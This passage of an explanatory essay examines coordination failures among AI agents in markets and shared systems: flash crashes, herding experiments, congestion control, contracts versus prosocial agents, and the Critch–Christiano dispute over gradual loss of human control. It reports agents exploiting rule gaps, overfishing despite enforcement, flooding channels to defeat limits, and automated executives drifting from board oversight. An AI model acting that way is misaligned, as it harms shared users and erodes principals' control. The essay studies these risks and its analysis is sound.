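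Kirilenko and colleagues examined trading records from more than 15,000 accounts and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders. These 16 had handled about a third of the volume on the three days before the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could absorb only a small part of a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. Yet the statistical relationship between their trading and price changes was the same during the crash as on the previous days.

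The fast traders' programs could therefore make things worse without malfunctioning, because behaviour that was harmless on a normal day did harm when one seller overwhelmed the market. The seller's program is a poorer example of good local behaviour, since few clients would want to sell regardless of price. Its role is also disputed. The data company Nanex argued that it only posted offers and waited for buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

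### Halts and price bands

The five-second pause began automatically when a chain of sell orders was about to push the price down too far. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. Trading then reopened with an auction at a single price. The recovery is encouraging, but it is only one case, and we can't tell from it whether the pause or the auction mattered more. The pause also covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling.

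US regulators later introduced price bands for individual shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Such a band would have blocked the absurd trades of 2010 while allowing other trades to continue.

Bands can also make it harder for traders to correct prices. On 24 August 2015, the bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading halts, many of them in funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally buy such a fund when it becomes cheaper than the shares it holds, which pushes its price back up. This was hard to do when they couldn't trade the fund or some of those shares.

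A trading halt can hasten the fall it is meant to stop. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier than they otherwise would, which makes the halt more likely. AI agents loyal to their users would have the same reason to sell early, because their users might not be able to sell later.

China's experience in January 2016 fits this worry. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if a leading index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days. The second time, prices fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of reopening, and regulators suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, so this doesn't prove that the rule caused the rush. But traders had a reason to rush, because the thresholds were close together and the second halt lasted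 for hours. They have much less reason to rush ahead of a five-second pause, so short halts should cause less of this problem, but they also leave less time for buyers to arrive.

### Trading in batches

An ordinary exchange handles orders one at a time as they arrive, so being slightly faster is valuable. When E-mini S&P 500 futures rise in Chicago, for example, a fund in New York that follows the same index should rise too. A fast trader can buy shares in the fund from sellers who haven't yet updated their prices.

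*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, 2015) found that such gaps typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap stayed about the same. Faster traders had only raised the speed that others needed to compete.

They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, 100 milliseconds and then carry out all the matching trades at a single price. Suppose one trader receives news 0.1 milliseconds before another. This lead matters only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of a batch, which happens one time in a thousand. Otherwise both can bid in the same auction, and the trader who offers the better price gets the trade.

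Later work by Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill estimated that races between fast traders made up about a fifth of trading volume in large London shares, and that ending them would cut the cost of trading by 17%. These estimates support the diagnosis, but the study didn't test batch auctions. The auctions' delay of up to a tenth of a second would do most investors little harm. A bigger problem is that traders who profit from speed could move to exchanges that still trade continuously.

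Batch auctions alone also wouldn't have prevented the Flash Crash, because the shortage of buyers lasted for minutes. Making agents act at the same time can be dangerous, as the two-road model shows. This is safer in an auction because the exchange works out a price from everyone's orders before anyone trades. The drivers in that model have no coordinator, so they learn that a road is crowded only after choosing it.

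Batches could also help markets run by language-model agents, but for a different reason. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, described earlier, agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, which rewarded speed. Holding proposals for a minute and showing them together would remove that reward, although agents might still favour the one listed first.

### Will AI traders move together?

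Financial authorities worry that AI agents could sell together on a much larger scale. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned in February 2025 that generative AI could "lead to herding behavior and the concentration of risk", InvestmentNews reported. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Barr pointed to traders' reliance on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. He also said that agents might move deposits faster than banks could respond.

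Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave a similar warning in June 2026, saying that trading agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned of collusion and a loss of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

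These warnings don't show how likely herding is. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve survey in which 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, but they pointed to cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing AI profits.

The best-known experiment suggests that language models may herd less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, took a study of 32 financial professionals and repeated it with four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Agents traded one at a time in an asset that was worth either 0 or 100. Each saw the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time. An agent herded if it followed the majority of earlier trades regardless of its own signal.

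The models acted on their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They never herded in the main experiments, but they often ignored useful information in the price. One agent bought at about 15 despite a bad signal and four sales in a row, because it reasoned that a bad signal still left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100.

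In one version of the game, herding would have been the best choice in over a third of decisions. When Hansen and Lee told the agents at each step whether herding was optimal, the agents herded in 47% of decisions in that version, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit might therefore also make them herd.

The models could share odd mistakes too. When the researchers used red for a good signal and green for a bad one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

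The study's narrow definition of herding leaves out much of what worries the authorities. Each agent in the experiment had its own signal, but many real agents may read the same news and interpret it the same way. If eight agents all receive the same bad signal and value the asset at 30, all of them will want to sell at 50, but none will be herding in Hansen and Lee's sense, because each is following its own signal. Hansen and Lee acknowledge the danger of many traders relying on the same models but leave it to other research.

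Later studies give mixed results on herding. In a simulated stock market, *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) told agents how many others used each trading style. Even agents meant to have a herding tendency did not consistently follow the majority. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), however, cites one study in which models copied analysts' ratings and another in which optimism spread among up to 1,000 simulated investors and produced bubbles. It adds that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets. *Machine Spirits* (2026) finds that it is hard to predict whether a market with language-model traders will produce a bubble.

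### How the internet stopped collapsing

The internet had a similar crash in October 1986, when the data rate between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. When the network became busy, computers treated delayed packets of data as lost and sent them again. The extra copies made the network busier, which caused more delays and more copies.

Van Jacobson, a researcher at one of the two sites, described a remedy in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). Each sender limits the number of packets it has in transit and adjusts that number according to what happens:

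1. A new connection starts with a single packet and quickly speeds up.
2. Once it is near the rate at which it last ran into trouble, the sender adds only one packet per round trip as long as everything arrives.
3. When a packet is lost, the sender takes this as a sign of congestion and halves its limit.
4. If packets keep getting lost, it waits longer before each new attempt.

Senders have to cut their traffic sharply because queues on an overloaded network can grow exponentially, and the cuts have to be at least as fast as that growth. Increasing traffic slowly afterward makes the next overload smaller.

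The rule also leads senders towards equal shares without anyone knowing how many senders there are. Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per round trip, and sender A uses 80 while B uses 20. The next increase causes losses, so both halve their rates, to about 40 and 10, which cuts the gap between them from 60 to 30. They then add packets at the same pace until the link is full again, at 65 and 35. Halving again cuts the gap to 15.

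The traffic keeps fluctuating, but within limits. In this example, total traffic moves between 50 and 100 packets, so about a quarter of the link's capacity goes unused on average. Routers can fill the gaps by keeping a queue of waiting packets, but then every packet takes longer to arrive.

Senders can also slow down and speed up together, because a full router may drop packets from many connections at once. In 1993, Sally Floyd and Jacobson proposed that routers drop a few packets at random before their queues fill up, so that senders back off at different times.

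All this depends on senders following the rule. If B ignores losses and keeps sending 90 packets, A can reach only 10 before it has to halve, so A averages about 7.5. A loyal agent would gain by behaving like B, and if everyone did so, the network could collapse again. The rule works largely because operating systems include it and most users never change it. AI agents could get around it by opening many connections, each of which gets its own share. Routers can give each sender a separate queue so that a sender's excess traffic mostly delays its own packets, but they have to know which connections belong to the same sender.

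### Slowing down AI agents

The agents that overwhelmed Anthropic's job queue, described earlier, could have used something like Jacobson's rule. A fixed rate limit would be simpler. If a system can handle 1,000 requests a minute, limiting each of 100 agents to 10 a minute prevents overload. But if only 20 agents are active, 80% of the capacity goes unused. Jacobson's rule would let those 20 speed up, but they would occasionally overload the system.

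Agents should also wait a random time before retrying, because agents that collide and then all wait exactly one second will collide again. If ten agents each pick one of ten time slots at random, and an agent succeeds only if it has a slot to itself, about four succeed on average. With 100 slots, about nine succeed, but the round takes ten times as long. Software should pick the random times, because the earlier minority-game experiment suggests that language models don't randomise reliably.

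Delaying information is riskier than delaying actions. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a prediction market could publish agents' total positions late to stop them from copying early bets. This makes sense if agents follow the crowd, but if they are trying to avoid the crowd, old information can make them overshoot.

The two-road model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the agents learn each day's travel times a day late. In a new calculation with the model's earlier notation, the next day's gap from the best split is about

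today's gap − ab(1 − b) × yesterday's gap.

The traffic now settles only if ab(1 − b) is below 1, whereas the limit was 2 with prompt information. In the earlier example, the largest number of cars that can settle falls from 9,500 to 4,700, and to 2,900 with another day's delay. Staggering the adjustments raises the limit, so designers should give agents prompt information about congestion but spread out their responses.

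Delayed information didn't prevent bank runs in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026). Fifteen agents with deposits in the same bank decided over twelve rounds whether to withdraw. They couldn't communicate, and they saw the bank's overall condition one round late. The bank could survive if they left their money in, but it failed in 77% of simulations across seven models.

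Letting the agents form coalitions reduced failures to 26%. Members committed to keeping their money in the bank and had to give notice before leaving. The notice period slowed withdrawals, but members could also see how much money others had committed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the delay itself helped. A bank run also differs from the two-road traffic problem because it ends in a bad outcome that no agent can recover from alone. Slowing it down helps only if the agents use the time to reassure one another. The delay also hurts depositors who need their money at once.

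Limits on speed and volume need enforcement from outside the agents. Lee and colleagues warn that agents could defeat a turn-taking rule by flooding the channel with messages. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) cites earlier research in which changes to a system's structure controlled herding better than instructions in the agents' prompts.

Even an enforced halt may come too late. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that monitoring and circuit breakers can't reduce the chance of an irreversible harmful action. They recommend limiting how many institutions depend on any one model. Their proof assumes that no check can stop the action before it takes effect, which is not always true. For instance, a bank can hold a large payment for an hour so that someone has time to cancel it, though honest customers would have to wait too.

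## Are good rules and intelligence enough, or must agents care about others?

Tolls, contracts, fines and speed limits act on agents from outside, and none can depend on something nobody can check. Huang and colleagues argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that such rules will therefore always lose some welfare, and that agents must give weight to others' welfare to recover it. Other researchers doubt that this is necessary. They expect sufficiently loyal and capable agents to work out good deals for their principals.

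### What a contract can't cover

An incomplete contract does not distinguish between all the situations that matter. Economists give several reasons why people sign such contracts. Both parties may know a fact that neither could prove in court. Unlikely events may not be worth a clause, and some situations are too complex to describe. Enforcing a clause may cost too much, and the parties sometimes leave terms vague on purpose.

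The two companies whose agents share a server might sign a contract that caps the number of requests. On most nights this is the right rule. But one night in ten, the service is about to delete its data, and the companies would get 4 each if both agents flooded and only 2 each if both held back. Nobody can prove afterwards which kind of night it was, so the cap always applies. The companies together lose 4 on each emergency night, or 0.4 a night on average. Huang and colleagues use the term "incontractible cell" for a set of situations that a contract has to treat alike, although no single choice is best in all of them.

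A cleverer contract could avoid this loss by dropping the cap and, like the contract described earlier, making an agent that floods alone pay 2.5. On an ordinary night, it is then an equilibrium for both agents to hold back. On an emergency night, it is an equilibrium for both to flood, as long as an agent that held back alone would get less than 4. The same contract supports the right outcome on both kinds of night because the agents know which kind it is.

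The theorem therefore needs a stronger premise, which the paper calls strict incontractibility: under every available mechanism, there are some situations in which no best outcome is an equilibrium. The rest takes one step. In those situations, even the best equilibrium falls short of the best outcome, and in all others an equilibrium can at most match it, so average welfare is lower than it could be. The loss is at least

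(probability of the least likely situation) × (smallest loss from any outcome that isn't the best).

This is above zero but could be tiny. The premise also assumes nearly all of the conclusion, so the argument depends on whether the premise holds in real settings.

Some agents must care about others. Suppose two agents each write half of a program. Testing one half thoroughly costs the agent's own company 2 and is worth 1.5 to each company. Together the companies gain 3 − 2 = 1, but the agent's own company loses 0.5. If the contract can depend only on whether the code arrived, the agent gets the same payment whether or not it tests, so no payment, however large, makes testing worthwhile for its company. Both agents skip testing, and the companies miss a combined gain of 2.

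Penalties can work if testing leaves some evidence. If testing cuts the chance of a serious bug from 50% to 10%, a penalty of 1.25 per bug is enough, since 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. If it cuts the chance only from 50% to 49%, the penalty has to be 50, which a small company may not be able to pay. Huang and colleagues prove that their premise holds in social dilemmas where defection leaves no evidence, or where penalties can't be large enough to outweigh the temptation. These conditions probably cover much of the work people would like to give to agents, such as research or review. But agents may leave better evidence than people do, because their owners can record every command they run.

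The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more general objection in 1999. They argued that if the parties can forecast the possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, a contract written in terms of payoffs can be as good as one that describes future situations. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists have disputed these assumptions, since people have limited foresight and the problems are complex. The reply may be weaker for AI agents, which could commit not to renegotiate by putting a contract into code that neither side can change.

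Huang and colleagues concede that their premise fails if a contract can cover everything relevant or if payments can be unlimited, but they consider such settings unrealistic. In the preprint's abstract, they write that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate the loss. In the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, they changed this to the safer "no common mechanism".

### Counting other people's payoffs

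The proposed remedy is to change what the agent wants. A prosocial agent in this model maximises

own payoff + λ × total welfare,

where λ (lambda) is zero for a selfish agent and total welfare includes the agent's own payoff. In the testing example, thorough testing lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the total by 1, so an agent with λ above ½ tests without any contract.

The server case requires a larger λ. If the other agent holds back, holding back is worth 3 + 6λ and flooding 5 + 5λ, so holding back is at least as good once λ reaches 2. If the other agent floods, holding back is worth 5λ and flooding 1 + 2λ, so a λ of ⅓ is enough. An agent with a λ of at least 2 therefore does at least as well by holding back, whatever the other does. Such an agent can still favor its own company, since at a λ of exactly 2 it counts its own company's payoff one and a half times as much as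 the other company's. With λ between ⅓ and 2, an agent floods if it expects the other to hold back and holds back if it expects the other to flood.

Huang and colleagues also prove that if the best outcome is already an equilibrium among selfish agents, it remains one when all of them become equally prosocial. This doesn't rule out new, worse equilibria, which altruism can create in congestion games. Prosocial agents also have to know which outcome is best. They can make up for a fact missing from a contract only if they know it themselves.

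The total that agents maximise also has to include everyone affected. If sellers' agents maximised only the sellers' combined profit, they would form a cartel and need no threats to maintain it.

### Contracts against concern

Huang and colleagues tested contracts and prosocial instructions on five models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. In one set of games, two agents faced a prisoner's dilemma in which each also chose high or low effort. Their contract could cover the main action but not the effort. Some contracts were informal, while others were turned into code that could fine an agent, transfer points or override its action. The table shows how often the agents reached the highest possible total.

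| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Informal contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| No stated aim | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Maximise the total payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Selfish agents under an enforced contract usually took the agreed action but put in low effort, as the theory predicts. When agents had no effort level to hide, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 percentage points to 16, which could be due to chance.

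The agents in the bottom row were told to maximise exactly what the experiment measured, so their results are less impressive than they look. The middle row is more interesting because agents with no instruction to be selfish or generous did nearly as well as the prosocial ones once they had an agreement, even an unenforced one. At least some of the prompts told them to "honor your commitment", which may explain much of this result. An agent that keeps to the spirit of its promises might therefore do much of what prosocial agents are supposed to do, without weighing anyone else's welfare.

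In a stag hunt with hidden effort, selfish agents under enforced contracts reached the highest possible total payoff only 32% of the time, but they earned 87% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract, compared with 63% in the prisoner's dilemma. The 32% figure counts only perfect outcomes, so it makes the stag hunt result look much worse than it was.

In the other experiment, five agents fished in a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. In the simplest version, the fish they left each month doubled, up to that limit, so they could catch 50 tons a month, or 600 a year, indefinitely. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the lake collapsed. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the group's catch by about 120 tons on average and made the stock last about four months longer. Informal contracts added about 30 tons. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons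 when the growth rate was fixed and had no clear effect when it varied.

This is a weak test of the theorem, because with a fixed growth rate the agents could have written a perfect rule of ten tons each. Instead they set limits that were too low, and when an enforced contract was provably inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds. Better negotiators might avoid these drafting mistakes. Still, selfish agents tried to overfish in 28.2% of rounds even when the code would stop them, so they would probably have exploited any gap in the rules.

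Huang and colleagues also estimated each model's λ from how it played ordinary one-off games without instructions to be selfish or prosocial. GPT-4o's λ was at least about 4, which would be enough for the server. The estimates for the four other models, including GPT-5.4 at 0.11, were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits *CoopEval*, where newer models consistently defected in one-off dilemmas. But newer models can still care about others, since Claude Fable 5 often protected another agent at its own expense in Malenfant's study.

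### Can an agent prove that it cares?

On the shared server, a prosocial agent still earns its company 0 against a selfish rival, so few companies would want to send one. This remains true even if some of the other agents are prosocial. If a share q of the agents that a company's agent meets are prosocial, the company earns an average of 3q per meeting by sending a prosocial agent and 1 + 4q by sending a selfish one. A selfish agent earns more for every value of q, so the companies choosing the agents now face the dilemma that the agents faced before.

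Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that a single selfish agent can be enough to make a group collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code and work only with those that are verifiably prosocial. The inspection wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose prosocial agents always pass, a share e of selfish agents pass too, and prosocial agents flood against anyone who fails. Sending a prosocial agent then pays at least as well as sending a selfish one if

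e ≤ 2q / (1 + 3q).

The inspection can wrongly pass at most 40% of selfish agents if half the population is prosocial, but only about 15% if a tenth is, so the first companies to adopt prosocial agents need the best inspections. The agents also need an extra rule to stop them holding back against known exploiters, because they would still hold back if they simply maximised their prosocial objective.

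Deciding what to inspect is harder, because a language model has no line of code containing λ. An agent could reveal its prompt, but its partner would need proof that the agent was using it, and a model may not follow its prompt under pressure. Researchers could instead train concern for others into the model itself. That concern would be harder to remove, but also harder for an outsider to see.

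Prosocial agents would have less need to identify which others are prosocial if they could convert those who aren't. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can convert their teammates in a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. Teammates spoke in turn, then voted on whether the team should cooperate. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on cooperative arguments written by a larger model, Kimi-K2. One trained agent among four ordinary ones raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%.

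Most of this effect came from what the agent said. When it could announce its vote but not explain it, cooperation fell to 38%. The trained agents also influenced teammates running on other models. One of them raised cooperation among Llama agents from about 65% to 92%, but its effect on Mistral agents was smaller and less consistent.

However, persuading a teammate is easier than persuading a rival, because teammates share the result of their vote. The training data also contained only examples of agents cooperating and giving principled reasons for it, no matter how the opponent behaved. An agent trained this way might talk its team into being exploited. After Hsing and colleagues replaced the trained agents with ordinary ones, they found that the teams had not fully internalised the norm.

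They also tested the model in a simulated economy in which agents trade sugar and spice to survive. Trained agents completed a trade in 91.5% of encounters, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents, although both groups had instructions to exploit others. All 100 agents in the successful group had the training, so the test shows that the training carries over to another setting but doesn't show that cooperation spreads there. Cheating spread from agent to agent in Vaid's experiments, so a population's norms may depend on whether its members first meet examples of cooperation or cheating.

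### Would capable, loyal agents solve the problem for us?

Some researchers think that if every AI system were capable and aligned with its own user, the systems would mostly coordinate well on their own. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) argues against relying on this. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade one member not to go.

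The main example of harm is a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with each other, too fast for boards and regulators to follow. They supply people with cheap goods for years but gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, until nobody can survive. Critch retells the story with engineering automated before management, and again with banks that keep pace by automating themselves. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure drives it. In a shorter story, two countries try to deter each other with automatic retaliation, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone.

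Critch draws two lessons from these stories. One is to give every agent strong preferences against pushing humans aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure and build more cooperative ways for companies and countries to interact. Critch calls both valuable and arguably necessary.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for work on training AI with human feedback, replied that the companies in the Production Web are simply misaligned. He argued that a company aligned with its shareholders might produce as much as its rivals, but would use the proceeds for their benefit. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board about where things were heading, and if food or oxygen ran short, would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. Christiano asked at which decision a loyal system would stop serving its owners. The story partly supports his reading, since it describes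 the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training.

Christiano also argued that owners who spend some of their wealth on human values lose ground to competitors only slowly. He estimated that if one owner reinvests 95% of their income and spends the rest on people, while everyone else reinvests 99%, that owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the amount reinvested, the fall is only about 31%. Either way, the owner would remain rich enough to look after people for a very long time.

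Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In Critch's scenario, an automated chief executive at first checks in with its board often. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to make more decisions alone. It warns the board that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and then obeys. Every board does the same, though each wishes the others would stop. Christiano considered it a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its board satisfied day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants.

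Part of this dispute is about what "alignment" means. The agents in Critch's story are aligned if that means following instructions, but not if it means serving what the principal would want on reflection. Under the first definition, the story works like the flooded server, with boards in place of companies. But even an agent that understood its board perfectly might have no good option, because its company would fall behind if it insisted on check-ins, and it couldn't make the other companies slow down.

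The rest of the disagreement concerns bargaining. Others in the discussion argued that loyal AI advisers would warn political leaders if they were heading for disaster, and that only a few governments would need to agree, as governments have so far managed to avoid nuclear war. They added that loyal agents could even help design more cooperative successors. This argument is most convincing when the harm is enormous, visible and shared, because every party then wants a deal. Critch's worry is strongest when each step away from human control is small and profitable, because nobody then sees a reason to start negotiating. Even excellent negotiators will miss some worthwhile deals if each side can gain by hiding what it would accept.

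Critch also suggested that the parts of rival companies devoted to production would cooperate more easily with each other than people do, because their aims are simpler. Christiano doubted this because a company that freely shared its methods with a foreign rival would lose business to companies that charged for theirs, so competition should eliminate that kind of cooperation. This seems to be the weakest part of the Production Web argument, since competition can explain why each company hurries but not why rivals would combine against their owners.

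### Does intelligence help?

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that the way developers build AI makes this kind of help unlikely. They call the usual approach solipsistic because it treats the world as a fixed source of data and other agents as things to predict. But once a system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems respond to it. A navigation agent might learn from last year's traffic that the narrow road is quick, but the road stops being quick when every driver uses the agent. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the sooner others adapt and the pattern disappears.

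In one imagined scenario, reservation agents in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables, although every system has done its job well.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that greater intelligence would not be enough to foresee these reactions, because others can react to a prediction and change the outcome. Decades of better models haven't made financial markets predictable over long periods, because traders act on any pattern they find. An agent can model another agent's model of itself, but it has to stop after some number of levels, and there it treats the other agent as fixed again. Trivedi and colleagues also argue on grounds of legitimacy that people should be able to contest a system's decisions and supply information it lacks, even if the system could predict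 everyone's reactions.

Two agents that can't predict each other can still sign a contract or take turns, so the limits on prediction, though real, don't show that intelligent agents can't cooperate. The claim in the paper's title is also narrower than it sounds. A solipsistic superintelligence in its extreme form can, by definition, anticipate everything except how others will respond to it, so its trouble with cooperation is unsurprising. Developers could avoid the problem by training and testing systems among agents that adapt to them, as the paper recommends. The paper also uses "cooperation" to mean a process by which a society chooses among possible equilibria, which doesn't require each agent to be prosocial.

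Trivedi and colleagues also argue that if scale were enough, cooperation should fail less often as models improve, but that more capable agents instead exploit patterns more aggressively. The experiments in earlier sections don't support a general claim that more capable models cooperate either better or worse.

| Task | Less capable models | More capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling scattered facts | 17% to 36% correct | Mythos 5: about 85% correct |
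| Three agents with conflicting instructions | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6: mostly force or no settlement | Mythos 5: truce in 98% of episodes |
| Trading in a double auction | GPT-5.4 mini: 91% of possible gains | GPT-5.4: 67% |
| Choosing the less crowded side | Gemini Flash-Lite: lost 0.26 points a round | Gemini Pro: lost 0.40 |
| Contributing to a common pot | GPT-4o: 3,932 points per group | o1: 740 |
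| Catching sepsis cases as a team | Sonnet 4.6: 1 point below a single agent | Mythos Preview: 59 points below |

In the first two tasks, agents did badly because they lacked information or misunderstood one another, and the stronger model overcame this better. In the auction and the common pot, each agent could gain by holding out or free-riding, and the stronger models' groups did worse. This pattern roughly fits both sides' expectations, but the sepsis task fits neither side's, because its agents had the same goal. The comparisons also use different models, mostly only one or two per side, so they can't establish a trend.

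None of these tests uses the setting most favourable to Christiano's view, where loyal agents face large losses for all their principals, have time to negotiate, and can make binding agreements. *CoopEval* comes closest, because its enforceable contracts recovered most of the possible gains without any concern for others. A more direct test would keep those contracts, add hidden effort of the kind that defeated Huang's selfish agents, and compare increasingly capable models. If the stronger models found evidence of effort that a contract could use, intelligence would be making up for a lack of concern for others. If they only found better ways to hide low effort, the case for prosocial agents would be much stronger.
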